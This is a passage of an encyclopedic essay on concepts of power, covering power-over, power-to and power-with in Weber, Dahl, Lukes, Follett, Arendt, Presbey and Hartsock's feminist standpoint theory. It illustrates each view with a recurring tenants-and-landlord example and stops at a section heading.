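# Power-with and feminist accounts of power as capacity rather than domination

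## Power over people and power to do things

Social and political theorists have never agreed on what power means. One long tradition treats it as one party's ability to constrain or direct what another can do, usually called power-over. An older usage, which theorists call power-to, treats it as an agent's ability to bring about ends or outcomes, whether or not anyone else has to give way. During the twentieth century a number of writers, many of them feminists, argued that students of politics had focused on power-over and neglected nearly every other form of power. They thought one of the neglected forms was power-with, a group's ability to act together for a shared end, which exists only through the members' relations with one another. Mary Parker Follett and Hannah Arendt made early versions of this argument, and Nancy Hartsock, Virginia Held and Amy Allen developed it as feminist theory.

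All three kinds of power can exist in a block of rented flats. The landlord can evict a tenant, which is power-over. A tenant who knows some plumbing can repair her flat, which is power-to. The tenants can also withhold their rent together until the landlord mends the roof. This is power-with, because a tenant who withheld rent alone would fall into arrears without getting the roof mended.

### Getting one's way

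The classic definition of power-over comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that one party to a relationship is "in a position to carry out his own will" even when others resist, whatever that probability rests on. A landlord who prevails through the courts and one who prevails through charm both have power in this sense.

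The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wanted to define power in a way that researchers could measure. He started from the idea that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B would not otherwise have done. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, nobody would credit him with power, because they would have kept right anyway. But a policeman has power over drivers if he stands at a junction where most cars go straight on, waves them all to the left, and they turn left because of his signal.

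Dahl turned the contrast into a subtraction. Let w be something A might do and x some response by B. The amount of A's power, M, is then

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w).

Dahl illustrates this with a student called Jones, who has about a one in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The difference, M, is 0.98. If the threat changed nothing, M would be zero and Dahl would have no power over Jones's holiday reading, at least by that means. M can even be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

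In his later study of New Haven, Dahl counted who had proposed the measures that passed, who had vetoed other people's measures, and who had lost. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful often win by keeping a matter from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, went further. In a short book of 1974, republished almost unaltered with two new chapters in *Power* (Lukes 2005), he argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that no grievance arises. In the block of flats, Dahl's method would identify a landlord who wins a quarrel over the rent. Bachrach and Baratz would also notice a landlord who keeps damp off the agenda of the residents' meeting. Lukes would add a landlord who has led the tenants to believe that damp is normal in flats.

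Despite their disagreements, these writers shared the view that Lukes stated in 1974, that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Lukes rejected the alternative view of power as an ability. He was arguing against the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who tied power to the pursuit of collective goals, and Arendt, who tied it to people acting in concert. Lukes complained that such definitions hide the conflict, and with it the reason for studying power, which is to find out how some people secure the compliance of others. He also thought nothing would be lost by not using the word "power" in their sense. He proposed "influence" for cases where people affect one another without a conflict of interests. Tenants who talk each other into a rent strike would then be exercising influence among themselves, and would exercise power only when they made the landlord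 give way.

### Being able

Thomas Hobbes (1651) had used the word differently. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he defines a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, and people use them to acquire more. A person can have such means without anyone else resisting or losing. People can use them to command others, but also to do things like repair a boiler.

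The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defended this sense in 1972 partly from the word's etymology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able, and Pitkin concluded that power is whatever makes somebody able to do something. Etymology is weak evidence for how theorists should use a term now, but it does count against Lukes's early charge that power-to revises what people have always meant.

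Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, gave the fullest defence. He treated power as a disposition, an ability that a party has whether or not they ever use it. He also distinguished two senses of "can". "Ability" is what someone can do across a range of ordinary circumstances, and "ableness" is what she can do in her actual circumstances at the time. A tenant who knows plumbing has the ability to fix her boiler, but she lacks the ableness if the landlord has locked the boiler room or she can't afford the part. Considering only her skills would miss the effect of the locked door.

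An objection in Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015) applies to nearly all of these definitions. "Can" just means "has the power to", so it is circular to say that A has power over B if A can get B to do something. Parietti proposes treating power as a name for possibility, as opposed to necessity, and not as a thing that observers might detect. The objection seems correct, and Dahl does not explain what an ability is. But the dispute between power-over and power-to is mostly about which abilities deserve attention, and a circular definition can still identify those abilities clearly.

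### Having a power and using it

A landlord who has never evicted anyone may still be able to. His tenants know this, so they don't complain about the damp. A researcher who counted evictions, or even open disputes, would find none and might conclude that the landlord had no power over his tenants.

Lukes came to think that his own 1974 definition invited this mistake. In 2005 he wrote that it had been wrong to define power by its exercise, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use. Borrowing from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he described two errors. The "exercise fallacy" is to equate power with the events in which it is exercised, such as victories in decision-making. The "vehicle fallacy" is to equate it with the resources used to exercise it, such as wealth or weapons. Lukes's examples of the vehicle fallacy are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United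 States had military superiority but found that this was not the same as having power. Victories and resources are evidence of power rather than power itself, though a researcher may have little else to go on.

Much of the idea of power as capacity was already in the older definitions. Weber's phrase "in a position to" and Dahl's "can get" both describe abilities. Lukes observes that Dahl slipped, within a single article, from what A can get B to do to a successful attempt by A. Dahl's measure of power, M, does not require this slip, since the threat to Jones could have a value of 0.98 in a year when Dahl never made it. The problem arose in Dahl's New Haven study, which measured power by counting wins.

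Lukes made a second correction in 2005 that matters more for feminist accounts of power. In 1974 he had wanted to keep the word "power" for conflicts of interest, but he now conceded that people can also be powerful by advancing the interests of others, so harmful power-over is only one kind of power. He thought a better definition would refer to agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse. He treated power-over as one kind of power-to, which other theorists dispute.

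The latest edition of Lukes's book, *Power* (2026), keeps his dispositional view. The bookseller Hatchards lists its publication date as 19 March 2026, and the contents list from another bookseller, Hugendubel, shows a new introduction before the earlier introductions and chapters. In his preface to the republication, printed in the magazine Circus Bazaar, Lukes still describes power as a capacity that can have significant consequences without anyone exercising it. He now also sets "power over", "power with" and "power to" side by side and grants that all three deserve extensive analysis, though he says his book deals with the first. The best-known modern theorist of power-over therefore no longer denies that the other two are power.

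### Three feminist conceptions of power

Feminist theorists have used the ideas of both power over people and power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three conceptions in their work: power as a resource to redistribute, power as domination, and power as empowerment.

On the resource view, power is a good thing that men have too much of and women have too little of. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), listed power among the "critical social goods" that husbands and wives share unequally, along with paid and unpaid work, prestige, self-esteem and economic security. The aim is therefore to divide power more fairly.

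Theorists who think of power as domination mean power-over that is unjust or oppressive. Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* is the classic source. Beauvoir argued that men have taken the position of the Subject, who acts freely and pursues projects, while social conditions force women to be the Other, defined by reference to men. For Beauvoir, the wrong lies in this relation between men and women. It would be odd to describe it as a shortage of some good, because a woman could own a great deal and still be the Other.

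In the third conception, called empowerment, power is a capacity that people can gain separately or together. Many of its defenders also suspect that theorists in the rival tradition came to see power as power-over because they were themselves living under male domination.

In 1990 the political philosopher Iris Marion Young criticised the resource view, which she called the distributive model. She argued that power is a relation and not "a kind of stuff" that individuals hold in larger or smaller amounts. The block of flats illustrates her point, since handing the tenant half of the landlord's power to evict her would not improve her position. A reformer would have to change the terms on which the two deal with each other, for instance by changing the law on leases. Young also objected that the model directs attention to pairs of people, such as a particular husband and wife, and away from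 the institutions that put them in their positions. The landlord can evict only because there are courts, bailiffs and a law of property, all of which a study of landlord and tenant alone would leave out.

Following Michel Foucault, Young next argued that a distribution describes a single moment, whereas power exists only in action, in processes that go on over time. This conflicts with the dispositional view, and it is hard to see how both can be right. If power exists only in action, the landlord who never evicts anybody has none. Young could reply, correctly, that relevant processes are still going on, since the courts are sitting and the tenants are watching what they say. But the landlord would still be able to evict in a month when nobody thought about it. One can accept that power is a relation without accepting that it exists only while someone is acting on it.

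Young's last objection was that people who think of power as something people possess tend to picture domination as a few people holding most of it. She thought this picture might fit some societies but not modern industrial ones such as the United States, where power is widely dispersed but domination and oppression still closely shape social relations.

Dahl lends Young some support, even though he was as keen as anyone to measure power. He too held that power is a relation, and he admitted that he could not add up amounts of it. He could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl saw no valid way to decide who had more power, because no single scale covers the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Lukes thinks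 that people can and do compare overall power, but only by judging whose interests matter and how much. On either view, it would take a good deal of further argument to tell whether a plan to give women and men equal amounts of power had worked.

### Why the choice of definition matters

Morriss asked what people want a concept of power for, and his answers show why a single definition has trouble serving everyone. Some uses are practical, as when the CIA wants to know whom to bribe. Others are moral, as when people want to know whom to hold responsible. People also use the concept to judge a whole society, which can mean asking whether its citizens can meet their own needs or whether they are free from the power of others. Morriss insisted that these two questions can have different answers, because people may be powerless without being in anybody's power. He thought that if different social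 arrangements would have given them more power, that alone is a criticism of the society.

Hayward and Lukes (2012) test the point on housing in *Nobody to Shoot?*. Both agree that housing markets in older American cities work against poor people and members of racially oppressed groups. Lukes argues that to speak of power is to say that some person or body could have made a difference and is answerable for it. The term therefore covers landlords who discriminate and officials who could do something about the problem but don't. It does not cover the combined result of thousands of separate decisions by buyers, lenders and developers, which none of them could have steered. Hayward replies that people also make constraints of this kind, that they can often change them, and that a student of power who sets them aside leaves out much of what is unfree about the situation.

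Suppose rents go up across a city in this way, and the tenant who knows plumbing has to move to a place where the lease forbids her to touch the pipes. On Lukes's 1974 definition, it is hard to find anyone who exercised power over her. On Morriss's account, she has lost power because she can do less than before, whoever caused the loss. If her neighbours have to move as well, they can no longer organise a rent strike together, and this loss would not appear in a list of what each of them can do alone.

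Remedies also differ in which kind of power they address. A law against evicting tenants who complain reduces the landlord's power-over but doesn't teach tenants to make repairs. A free plumbing course adds to a tenant's power-to, but the landlord can still evict her after she has repaired the flat. Legal protection for tenants' associations might help with both problems, but only if the tenants trust one another enough to use it.

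## Power as acting together in Follett and Arendt

The term power-with comes from Mary Parker Follett (1868–1933), an American political theorist whose main subject was how a group becomes able to act together. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Mary Parker Follett*, she helped to open many community centres in school buildings. She later lectured to business managers about conflict at work.

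### Follett on developing power

In *Creative Experience* (1924), Follett wrote that the task is to learn how to develop power rather than where to place it. She called coercive power "the curse of the universe" and contrasted it with "coactive" power, which people build together as they work. She thought this power-with was "what democracy should mean in politics or industry".

Follett did not object to power-to. In *Power*, a 1925 lecture that her editors reprinted in the posthumous collection *Dynamic Administration* (1940), she defined power as the ability to make things happen. She complained that people who talk about power usually mean power over somebody. She didn't expect power-over to disappear, but she thought organisations could manage with much less of it.

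Follett's explanation of how people develop power jointly starts from her idea of circular response, which the Follett Foundation lists with integration as a central theme of *Creative Experience*. People who deal with each other are always reacting to something they have partly caused. In her example of a tennis game, B's return depends on A's serve, so A's next shot responds both to B and to A's own serve. Likewise, a manager who gives an order is responding to workers whose mood partly results from his last order. Follett argued that if the workers can influence the manager as much as he influences them, they may all become able to do things that none of them could do before. A manager can't hand this ability over, because it is a capacity that people have to develop themselves.

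A summary by IESE Business School gives two reasons why Follett thought power-over was a poor goal. The first was an analogy from law, in which a master had rights over a slave but rights with a servant. This isn't much of an argument, since a servant in the 1920s could lose her job and her home in one afternoon. The second was that people dislike having anyone lord it over them, which is true but shows only that power-over has a drawback. Follett's positive proposal is more interesting. She said the problem was not how to control people but "how all together we can get control of a situation".

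### Integration and its limits

Follett described three ways to end a conflict. One side can defeat the other, which she called domination, though she didn't mean the victory had to be unjust. Both sides can give something up, which is compromise. Or they can find an arrangement that gives each side what it really wanted, which she called integration.

Follett's simplest example, in the lecture *Constructive Conflict*, comes from a small room in the Harvard library. Another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Neither gave anything up, because he only wanted fresh air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off her. If they had left the first window half open, she would have been cold and he would still have found the room stuffy.

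In a second case, a dairymen's co-operative nearly broke up over who should unload their milk cans first at a creamery built on a slope. The men who came down the hill thought they should go first, and so did the men who came up it. As long as both sides took the platform's position for granted, one group had to wait for the other. The solution was to move the platform so that both could unload at once. The dairymen didn't have to become less selfish to reach it, but they did have to stop arguing about who should go first and ask why each side wanted to.

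Follett recommended the same procedure for disputes in general. The parties should bring their differences into the open and break each demand into its parts. They may then find that the parts they care about most are compatible, or come to value them differently. She thought compromise was less stable, because whatever each side gave up would come back as a new dispute.

Follett accepted the obvious objection that some interests can't be integrated. She said integration is impossible when two men want to marry the same woman, and usually impossible when two sons both want the old family home. But she thought that people give up too early and that far fewer conflicts are of this kind than they suppose. She may well have been right, though a handful of well-chosen examples can't show how common such conflicts are.

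A more serious difficulty is that the parties in her best examples were roughly equal. Neither reader could throw the other out of the library, and neither group of dairymen could run the co-operative alone. A landlord who can evict his tenants has much less reason to break his demands into parts, because he can get what he wants without learning what they want. The tenants may have to threaten a rent strike before he'll talk to them, and this threat is an attempt to gain power over him. Follett had little enthusiasm for unions that sought power over employers, but sometimes integration may become possible only after the weaker side has gained such power.

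### Arendt's five terms

Hannah Arendt reached a similar idea of power from a different direction. She had escaped from Germany in 1933 and written a long study of totalitarian government, and most of her examples are states, armies and revolutions. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* (Bernstein, 2011) recounts how her fullest statement of the idea grew out of a heated public discussion in New York about the legitimacy of violence. Student radicals at the time were quoting Mao's remark that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. Nancy Hartsock and Amy Allen both later drew on Arendt's account.

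In *On Violence*, Arendt (1970) thought that respectable political scientists held much the same view of power as Mao. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had written that "the ultimate kind of power is violence", and Weber had defined the state by its use of violence. She blamed this agreement partly on careless language. Political scientists used "power", "strength", "force", "authority" and "violence" as near synonyms because they assumed that the only important political question was who rules whom, and so treated all five as names for ways of ruling people.

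By power, Arendt means people's ability to "act in concert", which is more than the ability of each to act alone. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. To say that a politician is "in power" means that a number of people have empowered him to act in their name. According to Presbey (1992), in *Hannah Arendt on Power, Consent, and Coercion*, her model was the Mayflower Compact, in which settlers drew up rules for themselves and promised one another to obey them.

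Strength belongs to a single person or thing. Bernstein gives the example of Virgil's hero Aeneas, who would keep his prowess in battle even if his companions deserted him. Arendt thought that people who call somebody a "powerful man" are speaking metaphorically and mean that he is strong. However strong he is, enough people acting together can always overpower him.

Arendt wanted to keep the word "force" for the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the forces of nature" or "the force of circumstances". A flood has force in this sense, and so does a financial panic.

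Arendt defines authority as the ability to secure obedience without coercion or persuasion. A Catholic priest can grant valid absolution when he is drunk, because the authority belongs to his office. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, which treats the child as a tyrant would, or by arguing with him, which treats him as an equal. Arendt says laughter is the surest way to undermine authority. She also describes a small breakdown of authority on the New York subway, where a train's doors jammed and the passengers refused when staff asked them to get off. The line shut down for four hours, delaying more than 50,000 people.

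Violence, unlike the rest, requires implements. A knife multiplies a robber's strength, and better weapons multiply it further until they can replace it altogether, so an old man with a rifle needs very little strength of his own.

These definitions don't match ordinary usage, and Bernstein concedes that they look arbitrary at first glance. Arendt denied that they were, though she admitted that the five things seldom occur separately. Bernstein defends the definitions by arguing that Arendt's idea of power depends on her theory of human activity in *The Human Condition* (1958). There she distinguished labour, which keeps people alive; work, which makes durable things; and action, which goes on directly between people, without any material as an intermediary. Action depends on what she called plurality, the fact that many people share the world, each with their own point of view and able to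 start something new.

Arendt did not object to the violence that work always involves, such as killing a tree to make a table. But a ruler who thinks of politics as a kind of work will treat other people as material for a plan he has already drawn up. On Presbey's reading, someone who exercises power in Weber's sense, by carrying out his own will despite resistance, is not acting in Arendt's sense, because he isn't speaking to others as equals and has nothing to learn from them about what the plan should be.

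### Numbers and implements

Arendt described the extreme form of power as "All against One" and the extreme form of violence as "One against All". In her account, power depends on many people acting together, while violence can manage without them up to a point, but only if it has instruments.

For Arendt, the larger side doesn't always win, because power depends on how many people are prepared to act together, and an opinion poll may be a poor guide to that. At a German university, a single dissenter disrupted a lecture that several hundred students wanted to hear. In her view, the majority had declined to use its power rather than been overpowered. Nobody would do more than raise a hand for the normal procedure, and by sitting and watching the row, the students had become his allies. To show how much he depended on them, she suggests imagining one or a few unarmed Jews trying to disrupt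 the lecture of an anti-Semitic professor in Germany before Hitler. Similarly, the United States had enormously superior weapons in Vietnam but faced a badly equipped opponent that was better organised.

Power in this sense is not always benign. Arendt observed that a democratic majority unrestrained by a constitution can suppress minorities and stifle dissent very effectively without violence.

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt wrote that the power of people acting together "vanishes the moment they disperse". A government can stockpile rifles, but power, she wrote, "cannot be stored up and kept in reserve for emergencies", a line quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013). At best, people can bind themselves to one another by promises and agreements, which give the group some chance of lasting beyond the occasion that brought it together.

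Arendt writes that power vanishes when people "disperse", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this makes it unclear whether she thought of power as dispositional, that is, as a capacity people have even when they aren't using it. Suppose tenants agree to withhold the rent if the roof isn't mended, and then go home. If power exists only while people are acting, the tenants have lost theirs, yet the landlord still has reason to take their agreement seriously. It seems better to read "disperse" as meaning that the group breaks up, rather than that its members go home. Arendt's interest in promises supports that reading, because nobody needs a promise to do what they're already doing.

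### The argument against command and obedience

The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel had claimed that the essence of power is command. Arendt replied that if he was right, it would be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. Her argument against this view runs through several pages of history and examples, but its steps are roughly these:

1. If power is the ability to make people obey commands, then violence is the greatest power there is, because nothing produces obedience faster than a gun.
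2. Governments have always had far better weapons than their people. If violence were the greatest power, people armed with bottles and a few guns would never bring a government down.
3. Yet such people had brought down several governments in the previous 70 years and badly shaken others.
4. This happens when soldiers and police stop obeying. Until that moment the government's weapons are decisive, and after it they are useless or in the hands of the rebels.
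5. A government can't keep its soldiers obedient by threats alone, since somebody would have to carry out the threats, and that person would need a reason to obey as well. Their obedience finally depends on opinion and on how many people share it.
6. The power of a government is therefore the support of people acting together, and its commands work only while it has this support.

One of Arendt's recent examples was the Hungarian revolution of 1956, in which weapons changed hands within hours. Another was May 1968, when French students who had meant only to challenge the university system found that the government was collapsing as well. Arendt called this a textbook revolutionary situation that produced no revolution, because nobody except President de Gaulle was ready to take responsibility for governing. De Gaulle had to visit General Massu and other commanders in Germany and win the army's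 support with concessions. Arendt says he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

The argument is strongest on threats. No ruler can personally coerce a whole country, so some people must help him for reasons other than fear of him. Arendt thought even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The only exception she could imagine was a future army of robot soldiers, which would let one man do without helpers.

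The conclusion is less secure, because Weber, who thought power could rest on anything, could accept everything Arendt says about revolutions. He could say that when an army stops obeying, the ruler loses power because his chance of getting his way collapses. The history of revolutions is strong evidence against the idea that power rests on weapons, but it doesn't settle whether "power" should mean the ruler's ability to command or the support that makes it possible.

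Even if a ruler needs some people's support, it doesn't follow that everyone who obeys him supports him. Arendt sometimes treats all obedience as support, as when she says that civil obedience is only the outward sign of support and consent. But she also says that a robber with a knife can count on unquestioning obedience from his victim, who plainly doesn't support him. Similarly, if soldiers willingly point their guns at a population, the soldiers support the ruler, but the population may obey only out of fear.

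### Tanks in Prague

In August 1968, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of its Communist leader Alexander Dubček. Arendt described the encounter between Russian tanks and the Czechoslovaks' unarmed resistance as a textbook case of violence against power, each in its pure state.

Arendt thought that violence "can always destroy power," and she expected that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she argued that violence can't create power. A conqueror can make people obey while his tanks are there. To govern the country, however, he needs local people who will work with him, so he tries at once to set up a collaborating government. She thought governments are tempted to use violence when they can no longer get support, and she took the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia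 as evidence that the Russian government was losing power at home and abroad.

Later events give her view mixed support. Moscow did look for local partners, and in 1969 it got a compliant party leader, Gustáv Husák. In 1989, when huge crowds gathered in Prague and Soviet troops were clearly not going to step in, the regime gave way within weeks, much as Arendt would have predicted. But it had lasted about 20 years, a long time for a government whose founding act was a sign of weakness. Presbey, who is sympathetic to Arendt, admits that many violent governments look thoroughly entrenched. She also doubts that participatory groups are any more stable, and notes that Arendt herself thought the revolutionary councils she admired were often very short-lived.

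### An end in itself

Arendt argued that violence is a tool and so needs an end to justify it, while power is, "as they say, 'an end in itself'". She knew that governments use their power to pursue particular goals. But a group has to be able to act together before it can adopt goals, and it usually outlives any goal it adopts. She concluded that power makes it possible for a group to think about means and ends.

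This is a good argument that power comes before a group's aims, but it doesn't quite show that power is valuable for its own sake. Someone has to be able to read before choosing a book, but she might value reading only for the books. Members of a group also often have an aim before the group exists. The tenants wanted the roof mended, and would have been happy if the landlord had mended it before they ever met.

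Arendt drew a related distinction between legitimacy and justification. A group defends its legitimacy by appealing to the past, when its members first came together and gave rise to its power, whereas people justify an action by pointing to a future end. She held that power needs legitimacy but no justification, while violence can be justifiable but "never will be legitimate". The further off the end is, the weaker the justification for violence. Violence in self-defence is the easiest to justify because the danger is already present. Violence for the sake of a classless society several generations away would be among the hardest.

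Arendt was therefore not a pacifist. In November 1941, as Bernstein points out, she called in a New York newspaper for a Jewish army to fight Hitler. She hadn't yet worked out her theory of power, but the proposal fits it fairly well. The army would use violence for a near and obvious goal. Raising it would also require Jews around the world to act together politically, which she thought was valuable in itself.

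### Strategy and conflict

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas admired Arendt's account of where power comes from but thought she had left out much of what people do with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that her definition excludes strategic action, in which people try to impose their will on others. Politicians act strategically when they compete for office, form alliances against each other or outmanoeuvre rivals to keep their positions. Habermas thought all of this could be part of politics, whereas Arendt, on Presbey's reading, thought people who use words as weapons to win have stopped doing politics.

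The rent strike shows why the objection matters. When the tenants meet, hear each other out and agree to withhold the rent, they are acting in concert. But they withhold it to cost the landlord money until he gives in, not to reach an understanding with him. A theory that covered only the meeting would leave out this purpose.

Arendt's defenders can answer the charge that she forgot about strategy. She allowed groups to use their power for set purposes, but claimed that strategy can't generate power, and the tenants' strategy does depend on an agreement that the landlord had no part in. She still has no word for what the tenants now have over the landlord, since it isn't violence and she won't call it power.

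Habermas also accused Arendt of falling back on the old idea of a social contract to explain how power can last. The Hannah Arendt Center replies that he overlooked the difference between a promise, which keeps a person's identity stable over time, and a contract, which makes a group's action consistent. On this reading, Arendt's contract is a short-term structure that leaves the group room to change, unlike a stockpile of power. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, goes further and argues that Habermas's whole reading rests on basic misunderstandings. Habermas also thought that Arendt's exclusion of social and economic questions from politics led to absurdities. Piscitello (2025) argues that he misread her here as well, and that her distinction between the social and the political helps to explain the erosion of public space. Taken at face value, though,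 the distinction leaves it unclear whether a strike over a leaking roof would count as political.

In 1974 Lukes complained that definitions of power like Arendt's hide conflict, but this is only half right about *On Violence*. Arendt wrote at length about conflict, including torture and concentration camps, and she used "violence" for much of what Lukes would have called power. Lukes's alternative term, "influence", also poorly describes what happened in Hungary, where people took over the country's weapons in a few hours.

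Lukes is more convincing on the less overt kinds of power-over. A landlord may never have evicted anyone, for example, and still have tenants who are afraid to complain about the damp. He has used no violence, isn't acting in concert with anyone and has no special strength, and his tenants may not respect him. In Arendt's terms, his position depends on the power of the citizens who support the law of property, with bailiffs as a last resort. Her account usefully traces the tenants' silence to people who have never met them. But most people would also say that the landlord has power over his tenants, which her definitions don't allow.

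Critics say that Arendt's definition of power isn't neutral because it favours radical democracy. Presbey reports that the philosopher David Luban suggested in reply that Weber's definition may not be neutral either, since it favours whoever is ruling. Presbey adds that people may see a tyrant as invulnerable if they think of power as his ability to command, but may realise that they can withdraw their cooperation if they think of power as that cooperation.

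Bernstein defends Arendt's sharp distinctions as a deliberate method. When her friend Karl Jaspers accused her of exaggerating, she answered in 1952 that "it's the nature of thought to exaggerate". Bernstein thinks her stark separation of power from violence helps readers notice rare moments, such as the founding of the American republic, when people created something new mainly by arguing and making promises to each other. He grants that she idealised some of these moments.

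That is a good reason to distinguish power from violence, but a weaker one for calling them opposites, as Arendt did. She also wrote that nothing is more common than to find them together, and that violence serves as "the last resort of power" against criminals and rebels. If a group that acts in concert can keep violence in reserve, power and violence often work together.

### Followers and masters

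Presbey agrees with Arendt that power comes from acting in concert but denies that only free and equal people can do it. Arendt's ideal group consists of independent thinkers who reach agreement by talking, somewhat like a jazz band. But a classical orchestra also acts in concert, and its members follow a score they didn't write and a conductor they may not have chosen.

Presbey's main example is Malcolm X. As a member of the Nation of Islam, he saw himself as the mouthpiece and servant of its leader, Elijah Muhammad. He later left and developed his own ideas, which he preferred. Presbey accepts that he was more fulfilled after he left, but his years of devoted obedience had made the Nation of Islam more powerful. She also suspects that open debate can weaken a group, because the people who helped draft a plan know best what is wrong with it.

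Presbey draws a scale from Arendt's writings. Free consent, which people give after hearing all sides, is at one end. Manipulation, which plays on people's emotions, comes next, followed by propaganda, which wins their consent with lies, then threats, and finally physical violence. Presbey argues that a government can be powerful in Arendt's sense as long as people still cooperate willingly, even if they do so because they were deceived. Nazi Germany had a great deal of this kind of power, and Arendt described how mass support made Hitler powerful. The objection therefore succeeds against the picture of power as a conversation among equals, but not against the definition, which requires only that people act in concert.

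Arendt's definition of power as acting in concert can't support all the moral judgments she sometimes wanted it to, as her comments on student protest show. She praised the wider student movement for its courage and its will to act, but complained that Black students had "organized themselves as an interest group" and wanted to lower academic standards. Bernstein quotes this complaint and recalls that many readers condemned her remarks on the Black Power movement as racist. Students who organise as an interest group are also acting in concert, so her own definition implies that they had power, whatever she thought of their demands or of the violence she blamed on the movement.

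Slavery is the hardest case for Arendt's account of power, and she raised it herself. A master's slaves outnumbered him. Arendt wrote that even this rule, the most despotic domination she knew of, rested on a better organisation of power, "the organized solidarity of the masters", rather than on better means of coercion as such. In a footnote she cites Xenophon, who praised the Greek city because its citizens acted as bodyguards for one another against slaves and criminals.

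Arendt rightly offered this as evidence that violence depends on power, but it also shows that acting in concert can sustain domination. The masters stood together and may well have settled their differences by discussion. If legitimacy comes from a group's original coming together, their association seems to have been legitimate. The slaves had no part in it, but Arendt's definition of power does not require a group to include the people it affects.

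Presbey's defence separates the source of power from its use. A repressive government usually has a power base, such as a minority of the population, the army or a foreign superpower. Its members act in concert and may treat each other with dignity while they treat outsiders with violence. Domination uses up their power rather than generating it, because guarding people who don't want to cooperate takes a lot of resources, and it can never add the victims' willing cooperation to the rulers' own. She suggests that "power over" may just be shorthand for what a well-organised group can do to a badly organised one.

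This preserves Arendt's claim that coercion doesn't create power, but it means conceding that power-with can make oppression possible. The claim that domination uses power up is also doubtful in the case of slavery. Arendt says that slavery in the ancient world was meant to free citizens from household work so that they could take part in public life as equals. If so, the slaves' labour gave the masters the time to meet, debate and act together, and the masters' solidarity kept the slaves at work.

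## Hartsock's case against domination as the model of power

Arendt knew that Greek citizens could meet as equals only because other people did the work at home, but she kept that work out of her account of politics. The American political theorist Nancy Hartsock began with that work. In *Money, Sex, and Power* (1983) she asked how men's domination of women keeps going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also asked whether that domination had distorted how people understand domination. She concluded that most theorists had described power as it looks to those who have it.

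### Following the worker home

Hartsock took her method from Karl Marx. In *Capital*, Marx begins with the labour market, where a worker sells his time and an employer buys it. Either can refuse, and the wage is the going rate, so neither seems to dominate the other. Marx then follows them into the factory. If the worker adds enough value in four hours to cover his day's wage but works for eight, then on Marx's theory the employer keeps what the worker adds in the other four. The worker can't hold out for better terms for long, because he has nothing else to sell. The contract is real, but an employer who looked only at it would not see where his profit came from, and he would have little reason to look further.

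In 1923 the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács turned this into a claim about knowledge, arguing that workers can come to understand capitalism as a whole, while its owners' position keeps them from doing so.

Hartsock extended Marx's analysis of the worker to the home. In her description, the man who walked behind his employer now walks in front, and a woman follows him with the shopping and the baby. Marx had little to say about her, although somebody has to raise, feed and clean up after workers before a factory can employ them. Marxist feminists such as Silvia Federici have since built social reproduction theory around the question of who produces the worker.

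### What a standpoint is

Standpoint theorists hold that people's place in society affects what they can easily know, and that the people a society subordinates can come to understand some things about it better than the people it favours. Hartsock set out a feminist version in "The Feminist Standpoint", an essay in the collection *Discovering Reality* (Harding and Hintikka, 1983). In their introduction, Harding and Hintikka state the general idea that knowledge has to rest on experience, that experience varies with what people do, and that scholars had mistaken men's experience for everybody's.

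Hartsock thought that a standpoint is something a group has to achieve, and that women do not automatically see through male domination. The rulers' view shapes the arrangements in which everyone has to take part, so the ruled often share it. A tenant may well think of her rent as a fair price freely agreed, because the lease describes it that way. To get beyond this view, Hartsock thought, people need both careful analysis and what they learn by trying to change the arrangement.

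Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes a "social location" from a "standpoint". A social location is a person's position in a system of power relations, which affects what she experiences whether or not she thinks about it. A standpoint is a critical awareness of that position and of how it affects what people know. For example, the tenants of a damp building share a social location, and they begin to have a standpoint when they talk to each other and discover that the landlord has told each of them that hers is the only damp flat.

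### The argument in order

Hartsock applied this theory of knowledge to theories of power. Her argument goes like this:

1. What people do to make a living and keep each other alive shapes what they can readily understand. Theorists of power are no exception.
2. Where one group rules another, the two groups lead opposed kinds of life. The rulers' understanding will be partial, and on some points upside down.
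3. Most theorists of power have taken market exchange as their model of how people deal with each other. It gives them a picture of separate individuals with competing interests, each seeking control.
4. Men's upbringing and social position lead them to the same picture.
5. Women's work, especially raising children, consists largely in making other people more able. It suggests a picture of power as energy and competence.
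6. Women who have written about power have in fact tended to describe it in this second way.
7. So theorists who equate power with domination have generalised from the position of ruling men. People who start from women's lives can reach a better account, and one more useful for ending domination.

### Markets and rivals

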